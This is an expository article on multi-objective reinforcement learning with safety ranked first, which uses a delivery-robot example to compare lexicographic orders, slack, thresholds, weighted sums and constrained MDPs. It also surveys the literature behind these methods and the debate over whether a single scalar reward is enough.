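# Multi-objective reinforcement learning with safety as the highest-priority reward

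## Rewards with several components and what putting safety first means

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is usually a single number. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives several numbers, one for each thing its designer cares about, and needs a rule for comparing outcomes that are better on one objective and worse on another. One such rule is a strict ranking, in which the agent does as well as it can on the top objective and uses the next one only to choose among the options that remain. If safety ranks first, the agent considers its task, such as delivering a parcel, only when choosing among actions that are equally safe or nearly so.

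Driving is a common example. In *LexiSafe*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rank avoiding collisions above obeying traffic rules, and both above fuel economy and passenger comfort. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) applies the same kind of ranking to agents that must follow norms. A violation scores -1 and its absence scores 0, and the agent minimises the expected number of violations before considering ordinary reward.

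### Markov decision processes and value functions

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ giving the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$. The next state depends only on the current state and action. If something from the past still matters, such as a low battery, the designer has to include it in the state.

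A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. A reward that arrives $k$ steps later is multiplied by $\gamma^k$ before it is added to the sum. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward one step away counts for 90 per cent of its value, and one ten steps away for about 35 per cent.

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$:

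$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1} \;\middle|\; s_t = s, \pi\right]$$

The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same sum for an agent that takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ from the next step on. The Bellman equation ties the two together. It splits the future into the next reward and everything after it:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\right]$$

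For a deterministic policy $\pi$, which assigns one action to each state, $V^\pi(s)$ equals $Q^\pi(s,\pi(s))$. To find the best policy, most planning and learning algorithms repeatedly replace the value of the action $\pi$ chooses with the largest action value in that state. With a single discounted reward and finitely many states and actions, at least one optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

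All of this relies on the total being a sum. Roijers and colleagues stress this because some ways of combining objectives break this additivity, and the Bellman equation then no longer applies.

### Several rewards, several value functions

A multi-objective MDP differs from an ordinary MDP only in its reward function, which returns a vector, $\mathbf{R} = (R_1, \dots, R_m)$, with one component for each objective. Expectations and sums of vectors are taken component by component, so a given policy has a value function $V_i$ and an action value $Q_i$ for each objective $i$, and each pair obeys its own Bellman equation. For the agents considered here, $R_1$ is the safety reward, which scores harm or its absence, and $R_2$ is the task reward, which scores how well the agent does the task.

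Keeping a separate value function for each objective makes an agent's choices easier to explain, even before anyone decides how to rank the objectives. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a household robot that has smashed a vase. If the robot has a single value function, the only available explanation for why it did not swerve is that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451. Separate value functions might show that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by half a per cent. A person can then dispute that estimate, or accept it and dispute the priority given to avoiding the dog.

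When a reward has several components, the "best" policy is no longer well defined, because value vectors such as (3, 5) and (4, 2), unlike single numbers, have no order until someone specifies one. A policy is clearly preferable to another if its value vector is at least as good in every component and better in at least one, which is called Pareto dominance. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front, and choosing among them requires a further rule.

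### A delivery robot

A small example shows what such a rule has to decide. A robot must deliver a parcel from a depot to a goal elsewhere in the building. It can take a crowded corridor straight to the goal, or a side corridor to a junction where a ramp, a lift and a shortcut all lead to the goal. The rewards differ because the parcel arrives sooner, or in better condition, by some routes.

| Place | Action | Chance of collision | Task reward without a collision | Leads to |
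|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Crowded corridor | 0.02 | 10 | Goal |
| Depot | Side corridor | 0 | -1 | Junction |
| Junction | Ramp | 0 | 10 | Goal |
| Junction | Lift | 0 | 6 | Goal |
| Junction | Shortcut | 0.001 | 12 | Goal |

The safety reward is -1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. A collision ends the episode, and the robot gets no task reward for that move. Reaching the goal also ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9 for both components.

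The crowded corridor takes a single step, so nothing needs discounting. Its safety value is $0.02 \times (-1) = -0.02$ and its task value is $0.98 \times 10 = 9.8$.

For the routes through the junction one works backwards. At the junction the shortcut has a safety value of $-0.001$ and a task value of $0.999 \times 12 = 11.988$. Seen from the depot, both lie one step in the future, and the side corridor adds its own reward of $(0, -1)$:

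$$(0, -1) + 0.9 \times (-0.001,\; 11.988) = (-0.0009,\; 9.7892)$$

The ramp has value $(0, 10)$ at the junction and therefore $(0, -1) + 0.9 \times (0, 10) = (0, 8)$ from the depot. The same calculation gives $(0, 4.4)$ for the lift. The lift is exactly as safe as the ramp but has a lower second component, so the ramp dominates it. That leaves three policies to consider.

| Policy | Safety value | Task value |
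|---|---|---|
| Crowded corridor | -0.02 | 9.8 |
| Side corridor, then shortcut | -0.0009 | 9.7892 |
| Side corridor, then ramp | 0 | 8 |

A collision ends the episode, so the robot can have at most one, and the safety value is minus the probability of a collision, discounted for delay. The shortcut's collision probability is 0.001, which discounting reduces to 0.0009 because the risk comes one step later.

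No policy in the table dominates another, since every gain in safety lowers the task value, but the size of the loss varies widely. An agent that maximised task value alone would take the crowded corridor, running about twenty times the risk of the shortcut for an extra 0.0108 of task value, roughly a tenth of one per cent. Going from the shortcut to the ramp removes the remaining one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision and lowers the task value by 1.7892. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that second trade is worth making, but a strict priority for safety selects the ramp however much task value is lost.

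### The lexicographic order

The strict ranking takes its name from the way a dictionary orders words, by the first letter and then, only where the first letters agree, by the next. For two vectors $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ with $m$ components,

$$\mathbf{u} >_{\text{lex}} \mathbf{v} \iff \text{for some } k:\; u_i = v_i \text{ for all } i < k, \text{ and } u_k > v_k$$

*Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* (Xue, Bu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates lexicographic order with the vector (5, 3, 4), which beats both (5, 2, 5) and (4, 8, 1). The 8 in the last vector doesn't matter because the first component already decides that comparison. A policy is lexicographically optimal if, from every state, no other policy has a value vector that beats its own in this order.

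The robot's three policies have safety values of -0.02, -0.0009 and 0. The order ranks the side corridor followed by the ramp first, with values (0, 8), because its safety value is the largest. No other policy ties with it on safety, so task values don't affect the choice.

An agent usually has to choose one action at a time, from the permitted actions in its current state. These are the actions left after removing any that score too low on a higher-priority objective. With two objectives in a strict order, they are the actions with the highest safety value, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. At the depot, only the side corridor is permitted, because it can still lead to a collision-free delivery. At the junction, the ramp and the lift are permitted but the shortcut is not, and the agent chooses the ramp because it does better on the task reward.

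Even if the shortcut yielded 12,000 instead of 12, giving it a value of (-0.0009, 10788.2) from the depot, the robot would still take the ramp for 8. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states this preference as an axiom called Safety First. Under this axiom, adding any nonzero probability of catastrophe to a prospect that had none makes it worse than every catastrophe-free prospect. Anyone who would accept a one-in-a-billion risk of collision for a fast enough delivery does not hold this preference, so a strict lexicographic order misdescribes what they want.

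The order also sacrifices task value for even a tiny gain in safety. If the ramp has a collision probability of one in a million and the lift has none, the robot takes the lift, and its task value drops from 8 to 4.4. A lower-priority objective affects the choice only when several options tie for best on the higher-priority ones. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998) noted in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* that subordinate objectives are useful only if the main objective has more than one optimal solution. In the original robot problem, the routes tie because both have a collision probability of zero, but real risk estimates are rarely exactly equal.

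It also matters whether the priority applies during learning or only afterwards. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) say that their algorithms do not guarantee safety during learning, only a safe policy at the end of it. Their convergence result for learned action values requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. A robot that learned the table above in a real building would have to go down the crowded corridor many times, and sometimes collide there, before it had enough evidence to avoid it.

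### Slack, tolerance and threshold

Exact ties are rare, so nearly every practical method loosens the comparison. It can do this in three ways, which look similar in code but mean quite different things.

Slack is a deliberate concession. It states how far below its optimum a higher-priority value may fall for the sake of the objectives beneath it. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, distinguish the total slack $\delta$, which covers the whole future, from the per-step slack $\eta$, which covers a single choice of action. An agent that gives up $\eta$ at every step loses at most $\eta + \gamma\eta + \gamma^2\eta + \dots = \eta/(1-\gamma)$ altogether, so they set

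$$\eta = (1-\gamma)\,\delta$$

The permitted actions are those whose safety value lies within $\eta$ of the best one in that state. Suppose the robot's owner allows a total slack of 0.015. With a discount factor of 0.9, the per-step slack $\eta$ is 0.0015. At the depot, the crowded corridor is excluded because its safety value is 0.02 below that of the side corridor. At the junction, the shortcut is permitted because its safety value is only 0.001 below that of the ramp. The robot takes the shortcut, which gives values of (-0.0009, 9.7892) and uses only a small part of the total slack.

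The tolerance allows for error in the learning algorithm's estimates of the true action values and does not imply a willingness to take risks. If the algorithm estimates a safety value of -0.00003 for the ramp and 0 for the lift, a strict comparison sends the robot to the lift and loses 4 units of task reward at the junction because of a tiny estimation error. With a tolerance of 0.0005, the algorithm treats the two estimates as equal but can still distinguish the ramp from the shortcut, whose true value is 0.001 lower. Skalse and colleagues include such a tolerance in their action-selection rule, which keeps every action whose estimated value is within the tolerance of the best.

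That rule has the same form as the one for per-step slack, and these parameters are easy to misread or set wrongly. Raising the tolerance from 0.0005 to 0.002, for example, permits the shortcut, so the robot takes a risk that nobody decided to accept.

A threshold is a fixed level beyond which further improvement in an objective doesn't count. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) defines it by clipping each value $V_i$ except the last to $\min(V_i, \tau_i)$ before the comparison, where $\tau_i$ is the threshold for that objective. With a threshold of -0.01 on the robot's safety value, the crowded corridor policy stays at -0.02, while the shortcut policy at -0.0009 and the ramp policy at 0 both become -0.01. These two tie on safety, and the shortcut ranks first because its task value is higher.

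Slack and the threshold lead to the same choice here, but they behave differently when the environment changes. Tercan and Prabhu illustrate this with two travellers. One wants to arrive at most 20 per cent later than the fastest possible time, which is slack, and the other wants to arrive within 30 minutes, which is a threshold. If the roads are blocked, the first traveller's allowance grows with the delay, while the second may have no acceptable route. Similarly, if the ramp and the lift closed and every remaining route had a safety value below -0.01, clipping would no longer change anything and the robot would have to take the safest route left. Slack is measured from the best attainable value, so it would let the robot give up as much safety in a dangerous building as in a safe one.

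Readers therefore cannot tell from the word "lexicographic" in a paper's title how strict the priority is. Yang and colleagues describe theirs as a strict hierarchy, and training begins by minimising the expected safety cost. But they define the later stage as maximising reward over all policies whose expected cost stays within a budget $\kappa$. A budget above zero makes safety a threshold, so the final policy may be less safe than the safest one available.

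### Origins

The theory of ranked objectives is older than reinforcement learning. In 1954 Melvin Hausner studied expected utility theory without the axiom of continuity, which requires that for any good, middling and bad prospect, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as the middling one. As Shakerinava and colleagues recount, preferences that satisfy the other axioms can still be represented numerically, but by vectors compared lexicographically. The Safety First axiom that Shakerinava and colleagues propose is one way of violating continuity.

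In the 1970s, ordinal dynamic programming extended the use of preference orderings to sequential decisions. Dynamic programming solves a multi-stage problem one stage at a time, and until then it had normally assumed a numerical objective. Mitten (1974), in *Preference Order Dynamic Programming*, replaced the numerical objective with preference relations and gave sufficient conditions under which the stage-by-stage procedure still finds an optimal sequence of decisions. He thought the method would suit a dialogue between a person and a computer, and he had in mind public projects, for which a simple measure of cost or benefit is inadequate. Sobel (1975), in *Ordinal Dynamic Programming*, extended the work from a finite to an infinite number of stages and showed that if an optimal policy exists, then some stationary policy, which applies the same rule at every stage, is also optimal.

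Gábor and colleagues brought lexicographic ordering of objectives into reinforcement learning in 1998. Their opening example is the ass of Leibniz, which stands halfway between two plates of food. If it walks to one, somebody may steal the other, so it stays where it is and starves. They propose putting a threshold on the first objective by counting food only up to the amount the ass needs to survive. Once that need is met, policies are compared by the number of stolen plates. They note that Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which put the protection of humans above a robot's other duties, are also a ranked list of criteria. They give conditions under which an optimal stationary policy exists for vector rewards, and argue that the convergence of learning algorithms under the lexicographic order can be shown by analysing the components one after another.

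The experiment used tic-tac-toe, with winning or drawing as the first objective and finishing quickly as the second. Against opponents that played partly or wholly at random, the learner with two objectives won in about 3.3 moves on average, compared with about 4.2 for a learner with only the first objective. It also avoided defeat in a larger share of the possible endings, but mainly because the second component made unexplored moves look attractive, which had little to do with the priority order. The single-objective learner did about as well on this measure once the researchers gave it a standard exploration rule.

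Later, Wray and colleagues kept the ranking of rewards but added slack, let the ranking depend on the state, and supplied a planning algorithm called lexicographic value iteration. In their driving example, the car prioritises roads where it can steer itself when the driver is tired, with no slack, and the fastest route when the driver is alert, perhaps with a little slack in favour of those roads. Skalse and colleagues extended the approach to modern learning algorithms, including those with neural networks, and identified the 1998 algorithm as a special case of one of their own, with the tolerance set to zero.

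## Choosing between a priority order, a weighted sum and a constraint

A designer can give safety strict priority, add the safety and task rewards together with a large weight on safety, or maximise the task reward while keeping expected harm under a limit. The delivery robot can end up on the ramp under any of the three. The methods differ in the number the designer has to supply and in what the robot does when the building differs from what the designer expected.

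### The robot under each specification

A weighted sum gives the robot the single reward $wR_1 + R_2$, where $w$ is the weight on safety. Values are sums of rewards, so the weighted value of a policy is $wV_1 + V_2$. From the depot, the three policies worth considering have these weighted values:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{crowded corridor:} \quad & 9.8 - 0.02w \\
\text{shortcut:} \quad & 9.7892 - 0.0009w \\
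\text{ramp:} \quad & 8
\end{aligned}
$$

The crowded corridor and the shortcut tie when $0.0191w = 0.0108$, at a weight of about 0.57. The shortcut and the ramp tie when $0.0009w = 1.7892$, at a weight of 1,988. The robot therefore takes the crowded corridor at weights below 0.57, the shortcut at weights between 0.57 and 1,988, and the ramp at weights above 1,988.

The weight is the amount of task reward the owner would give up to prevent one collision that would otherwise be certain. Each trip up the ramp earns a reward of 10, so a weight of 1,988 treats one collision as being as bad as losing the reward from about 199 trips. An owner who thinks the figure is closer to 50 trips should set the weight to 500 and let the robot use the shortcut. Under a strict priority order, no number of trips can make up for a collision.

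A constrained MDP sets a limit $d$ on the expected discounted number of collisions and maximises task value among the policies that stay within it. With a limit of 0 the robot takes the ramp, with 0.0009 the shortcut, and with 0.02 the crowded corridor. For limits in between, the best policy chooses at random between two routes. At 0.00045 the robot takes the shortcut half the time and the ramp otherwise, for a task value of 8.8946. At 0.01 it takes the crowded corridor in about 48 per cent of episodes and the shortcut in the rest. That mixture has eleven times the risk of the shortcut alone and raises the task value by only 0.005. The policy accepts this risk because the objective gives no credit for keeping collisions below the limit, so any task gain, however small, justifies going up to it.

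### A finite weight that reproduces the priority order

In any finite MDP where one priority order holds in every state, a weighted sum with some finite weight leads to the same behaviour as the order. The proof assumes that both rewards share a discount factor below 1.

Let $V_1^*(s)$ be the highest safety value attainable from state $s$. There are finitely many deterministic policies, because each picks one of finitely many actions in each of finitely many states. Some of them fall short of $V_1^*(s)$ in some state. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest such shortfall that is not zero. It is the minimum of a finite set of positive numbers, so it is positive. (If no policy ever falls short, all are equally safe and any positive weight will do.) Let $D$ be the largest difference between the task values of two deterministic policies in the same state. Now choose

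$$w > \frac{D}{\Delta}$$

and let $\pi$ be a deterministic policy that is optimal for $wR_1 + R_2$ from every state. Suppose $\pi$ were less safe than possible in some state $s$. Its shortfall there would be at least $\Delta$. Replacing $\pi$ with a policy that is as safe as possible would then raise the weighted safety term by at least $w\Delta$ and lower the task value by at most $D$. Since $w\Delta > D$, the replacement would have the higher weighted value, which contradicts the optimality of $\pi$. So $\pi$ is as safe as possible from every state.

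Any policy exactly as safe as $\pi$ from $s$ has the same safety term and a weighted value no higher than that of $\pi$, so its task value is no higher either. This makes $\pi$ lexicographically optimal. With three or more objectives, the designer can repeat the argument from the bottom of the ranking upwards, choosing each weight large enough to outweigh all lower-ranked objectives combined.

For the robot, $\Delta$ is 0.0009, the shortcut's safety shortfall measured from the depot. $D$ is 5.988, the difference between the task values of the shortcut and the lift at the junction. Any weight above $D/\Delta$, about 6,653, is therefore safe to use. The true changeover is lower, at 1,988, because the proof combines the smallest safety gap with the largest task difference, and in this building those two values come from different comparisons.

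The difficulty is that the designer has to know $\Delta$ before choosing the weight. If the shortcut has collision probability $p$, the ramp wins at the junction only when

$$w > \frac{12(1-p) - 10}{p} = \frac{2}{p} - 12$$

At $p = 0.001$ this is 1,988, at $p = 0.0001$ it is 19,988, and at $p = 0.000001$ it is 1,999,988. If a designer settles on a weight of 10,000 in the first building and then moves the robot to one where the shortcut's risk is one in ten thousand, the robot will use the shortcut. That is the right behavior if 10,000 accurately reflects how bad a collision is. But if the designer chose the weight to imitate a strict priority, it has failed to do so without any warning.

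A very large weight doesn't solve the problem for an agent that learns, because it also multiplies errors in the estimated safety value. With a weight of two million, an error of 0.00001 shifts the weighted value by 20, which is more than any delivery is worth.

### The same best policy but a different ranking

The proof concerns only the best policy. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask when a single reward can rank all policies in the same order as the original objectives. They prove that if any single reward can do this, a weighted sum can. No single reward can do it for a lexicographic order, except in degenerate cases, such as when one objective gives every policy the same value or two objectives always agree. They prove a similar result for an objective that maximises one reward once another has reached a set level.

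Two of the robot's possible policies show why. One uses the ramp on 99 trips in 100 and the shortcut on the other, while the second always uses the lift. The lift policy is slightly safer, so it ranks higher lexicographically. At a weight of 10,000, however, the mixed policy scores about 7.93 and the lift policy 4.4. A larger weight can reverse this comparison, but a mixture that uses the shortcut even less often will then score higher than the lift policy. Randomised policies can make the safety gap arbitrarily small, so there is no smallest gap for the weight to overcome.

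Whether this matters depends on how close training comes to the optimum. Skalse and Abate argue that finding the best policy is often infeasible in complex environments, such as robotics, so a reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies that training produces. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) adopt the same criterion in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* and compare 17 ways of stating an objective. They argue that none is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. Lexicographic methods rank policies correctly but lose some of the convenience of a single reward.

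Replacing the weighted sum with a more complex formula does not help either. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) notes that a single number can encode a priority order over integer costs but not over continuous ones. Suppose some function $u$ ranked all pairs of real numbers lexicographically. For each $x$, the numbers $u(x,0)$ and $u(x,1)$ would bound an interval, and the intervals for different values of $x$ could not overlap. Each interval contains a rational number, so there would have to be at least as many rational numbers as real numbers, which is false. The finite-weight proof avoids this problem because it compares only finitely many deterministic policies.

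### Priorities that differ between states

Wray and colleagues give an example in which no weights produce the lexicographic policy (their Proposition 6). It has four states in two pairs, and in each state the agent can stay or move to the other state of the pair. The rewards below reproduce the critical weights in their proof.

| State | Paired with | Reward on objective 1 | Reward on objective 2 | Objective ranked first |
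|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | $s_2$ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| $s_2$ | $s_1$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| $s_3$ | $s_4$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $s_4$ | $s_3$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Each state gives a reward on the objective that ranks first there, and its partner state gives none on that objective. The lexicographic policy is therefore to always remain in the current state.

Let the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ add up to 1. In the first pair, $s_1$ is worth $2w_1$ per step and $s_2$ is worth $w_2$. If these values differ, an optimal agent in the lower-valued state moves to the other, so staying in both is optimal only when $2w_1 = w_2$, which gives $w_1 = 1/3$. By the same reasoning, staying in both states of the second pair is optimal only when $w_1 = 2w_2$, which gives $w_1 = 2/3$. No weight satisfies both conditions, so "stay everywhere" is not an optimal policy for any weighted sum.

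This doesn't contradict the finite-weight proof, which assumes a single order for all states. If objective 1 ranked first everywhere, the lexicographic policy would be to move to $s_1$ or $s_3$ and remain there, and any $w_1$ above 2/3 produces that policy. In the counterexample, the agent's priorities change when it crosses from one state to the other. Wray and colleagues also show that such a policy is an equilibrium of a game in which each group of states with its own order is a player, and no player can do better by changing its actions alone. A weighted sum describes one agent with one set of preferences, but here there are in effect two agents with different preferences. A designer needs to worry about the counterexample only if the order changes with circumstances, not if safety ranks first in every state.

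### The axioms behind a strict priority

A designer might still ask whether a strict priority is a coherent thing to want, or just a convenient rule. Shakerinava and colleagues answer with expected utility theory, which starts from a person's preferences between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that four axioms are together equivalent to maximising the expectation of a single number:

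- **Completeness:** any two lotteries are comparable, even if the person is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them is preferable.
- **Continuity:** the axiom that Hausner dropped, under which some gamble between a good and a bad prospect exactly matches any middling one.

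If only the first three axioms hold, Hausner's theorem represents preferences by utility vectors compared lexicographically, but it does not specify how many components the vectors have.

The Safety First axiom settles that number. In symbols, for a catastrophic outcome $o^\dagger$, any two lotteries $p$ and $q$ without catastrophe, and every $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \;\prec\; q$$

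where $\prec$ means "is worse than". To see how this breaks continuity, suppose $p$ is better than $q$. A gamble between $p$ and catastrophe is worse than $q$ while any chance of catastrophe remains, and better than $q$ once the chance is zero. At no point in between is it exactly as good as $q$.

If continuity still holds among the catastrophe-free lotteries, two components are enough. Write a lottery as a probability $\alpha$ of avoiding catastrophe and a lottery $p$ over what happens in that case. Its utility is

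$$u = \big(\alpha - 1,\; \alpha\, u'(p)\big)$$

where $u'$ is an ordinary single-number utility for safe outcomes. The first component is minus the probability of catastrophe. The second is the expected task utility, with catastrophe counted as zero. For the crowded corridor, $\alpha$ is 0.98 and $u'$ is 10, which gives (-0.02, 9.8), as in the robot problem.

For sequences of events, Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom of memorylessness, under which past events do not affect preferences about the future. The resulting utility differs from the robot's values in two ways. Safety is not discounted, so a collision counts equally whenever it happens. All catastrophes are also equally bad, so a catastrophe cancels any earlier task reward. From the depot, the shortcut policy would have values of (-0.001, 9.7902) instead of (-0.0009, 9.7892). The task value is higher because the penalty for the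 side corridor is not counted in the one case in a thousand that ends in a collision. The ranking of the three routes stays the same.

They then prove that every finite lexicographic MDP has a stationary deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, if each component's discount multiplier is below 1. The proof takes the objectives one at a time. By standard MDP theory, the policies optimal for the first objective are exactly those that choose among its best actions in each state. Deleting all other actions leaves a smaller MDP in which every policy is equally good on the first objective. Optimizing the second objective in this MDP is an ordinary single-reward problem, and the proof repeats the same step for each remaining objective.

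For two rewards with a common discount factor, the finite-weight proof gives the same conclusion. Neither proof directly covers the utility derived from Safety First, whose safety component has a multiplier of exactly 1. To get the guarantee as stated, a designer has to discount the safety reward, as in the robot problem, or supply a separate argument. Such an argument is easy to give for tasks that end after a bounded number of steps, because it can work backwards from the end.

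### Why a constrained problem may need a coin toss

No such guarantee holds for constrained MDPs. As the robot with a limit of 0.00045 showed, the best policy may have to randomise. A weighted sum cannot reliably reproduce that policy, because at a weight of 1,988 the ramp, the shortcut and every mixture of them score the same. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) stresses the general point that a single reward maximised in expectation always has a deterministic optimum, but a goal such as gathering food while keeping risk within a survival budget may have only randomised optima.

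The best policy may also depend on where the agent starts. Suppose the limit is 0.0009. A robot that starts at the depot can always take the shortcut, because discounting reduces the shortcut's collision risk to exactly 0.0009. If the robot starts at the junction, the same risk counts as 0.001, so it can take the shortcut on at most nine trips in ten. The robot should therefore act differently at the junction depending on where the episode began, even though the routes ahead are the same.

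In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) trace this behaviour to the axioms. They construct a constrained problem that violates both independence and continuity. The robot example illustrates the violation of independence. With a risk limit of 0.01, the ramp is preferable to the crowded corridor, which breaks the limit. If each option is mixed half and half with the ramp, the first mixture is still just the ramp, worth 8, while the second uses the crowded corridor half the time, has a risk of exactly 0.01, and is worth 8.9. The second mixture is now preferable, even though both options were mixed with the same thing. Shakerinava and colleagues conclude that the convenient properties of optimal policies do not depend on continuity, since lexicographic preferences violate only that axiom and retain those properties.

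### The case against strict priority

The main objection to a strict priority order is that no gain in task value, however large, can justify any increase in harm, however small. Over a thousand deliveries, the robot that always takes the ramp gives up about 1,789 units of task value to prevent, on average, a single collision. That sacrifice may be right if a collision breaks someone's hip, but it is clearly too large if the collision only scuffs a skirting board. Wray and colleagues call the strict order "too rigid" because it rules out accepting a minimal risk for a large reduction in cost. Shakerinava and colleagues, whose axioms support the strict order, acknowledge that it suits only objectives that people cannot trade off, and that these may be less common in practice.

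The objection is stronger when every useful action carries some risk. Suppose the robot can also wait at the depot, which is perfectly safe, while every route carries at least a tiny chance of a collision. A strict priority on safety then keeps the robot at the depot forever, and it does nothing useful, much as the ass starves in the example of Gábor and colleagues.

The usual solution is to allow some slack, since a suitable amount gets the robot out of the depot. The designer still has to choose a number, but slack is an amount of risk, which an engineer can compare with accident records, whereas a weight is an exchange rate between collisions and parcels. Slack also caps the loss of safety however large the task reward becomes. If the task reward for the shortcut were 12,000 instead of 12, a robot with a weight of 2,000 would switch to it, while one with a total slack of 0.0005 would stay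 on the ramp.

Slack can make the robot's choices inconsistent, however. Suppose the robot has a total slack of 0.0195 and compares whole policies. With all routes open, the safest value is 0, so the crowded corridor, at -0.02, is just outside the slack and the robot takes the shortcut. If the ramp and the lift are closed, the safest remaining value is -0.0009. The corridor is only 0.0191 below that, so the robot switches to it for an extra 0.0108 of task value. Closing two routes that it wasn't using has made it choose a far more dangerous one. In pairwise comparisons, the corridor beats the shortcut, the shortcut beats the ramp and the ramp beats the corridor, which violates transitivity. The axioms that support a strict priority therefore do not support one with slack. Keeping the slack small limits the damage, but it's worth checking what the robot does when its safest options disappear.

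Another reply is to keep the strict order but reserve the top rank for serious harms. Injury to a person can rank first, while scuffed walls and damaged parcels become penalties in the task reward. The agent then no longer gives up any amount of task performance to avoid a minor harm, but tiny risks of serious harm can still stop it from acting.

### The dispute over a single reward

Researchers have also disagreed about whether one number is enough for intelligence in general. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Their reward is a single number, which they say can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk. They treat multi-objective learning as a special case and expect a solution to the general problem to cover it.

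Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that vector rewards are more general than scalar ones. A scalar reward is a vector with one component, so methods for vector rewards also cover scalar rewards, but not the reverse. They point out that a single number cannot represent a lexicographic order, and that weighted sums can miss some of the best compromises.

The robot example illustrates those missed compromises. If the shortcut's reward were 10.06 instead of 12, its task value from the depot would be about 8.04 and no other deterministic policy would dominate it. Its weighted sum would exceed the ramp's only at weights below about 50 and the crowded corridor's only at weights above about 92, so no weight would select it. This weakness of weighted sums matters for limits and thresholds, which can select such a policy if the robot may not randomise. It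 does not affect a strict priority in a finite MDP, because the proof above shows that a suitable weight exists.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue on safety grounds for keeping objectives separate. Silver and colleagues suggest that even a reward for collecting round pebbles could give rise to broad intelligence in an environment as complex as the natural world. Vamplew and colleagues answer that this possibility makes unrestricted maximisation of one simple reward dangerous. They add that people will disagree about priorities and change their minds, and that an agent with separate objectives can explain which trade-off it made and adapt when its overseers revise it. They concede that this would not guarantee control over a superhuman system.

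Later work has made the technical question more exact by focusing on the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's proposal that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of one reward. Silver and colleagues distinguish this from their own claim, which is about the abilities that arise from pursuing a single goal. Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward depending only on the latest experience can represent a set of preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth about delay. The fifth says that putting the same event before two possible futures scales the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor. A strict priority violates continuity, one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so by this theorem no such reward can represent it.

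Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, review this line of work and treat a reward as notation that has meaning only through the preferences it stands for. They discuss a result showing that every finite environment has at least one division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable that no such reward can express. A single reward also excludes values that are incomparable or incommensurable, so *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends being open to other languages for describing goals.

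A single reward can still make any deterministic policy optimal. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) observe in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, it can give +1 for the action that policy would take and -1 for any other. This works even for the counterexample of Wray and colleagues, since the reward no longer has to be a weighted sum of the original two. But the designer must already know the right action in every state, which leaves the agent nothing to learn.

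Silver and colleagues are right that one reward can produce the desired behaviour in a fixed and known environment. But in reinforcement learning the designer usually has to specify the priority before knowing the environment, and in that case Vamplew and colleagues have the stronger argument.

### Conditions that favour each specification

A weighted sum suits harms with a price that the people affected would accept, such as worn tyres, late parcels or minor damage covered by insurance. The designer can then use any standard algorithm, but should set the weight from that price rather than tune it until the robot looks careful, because a weight tuned in one building is a poor guide to the right weight in another.

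A constraint suits cases where someone else has already set the limit, such as a regulator that allows a certain accident rate across a fleet. A randomised policy is acceptable there because the rule applies to an average. The designer has to accept that the agent may use the whole allowance, and has to decide in advance what it should do if no policy can meet the limit. A lexicographic agent needs no such fallback, because there is always a safest option. If the limit is zero and some policy can meet it, the constraint and the strict priority order lead to the same policy.

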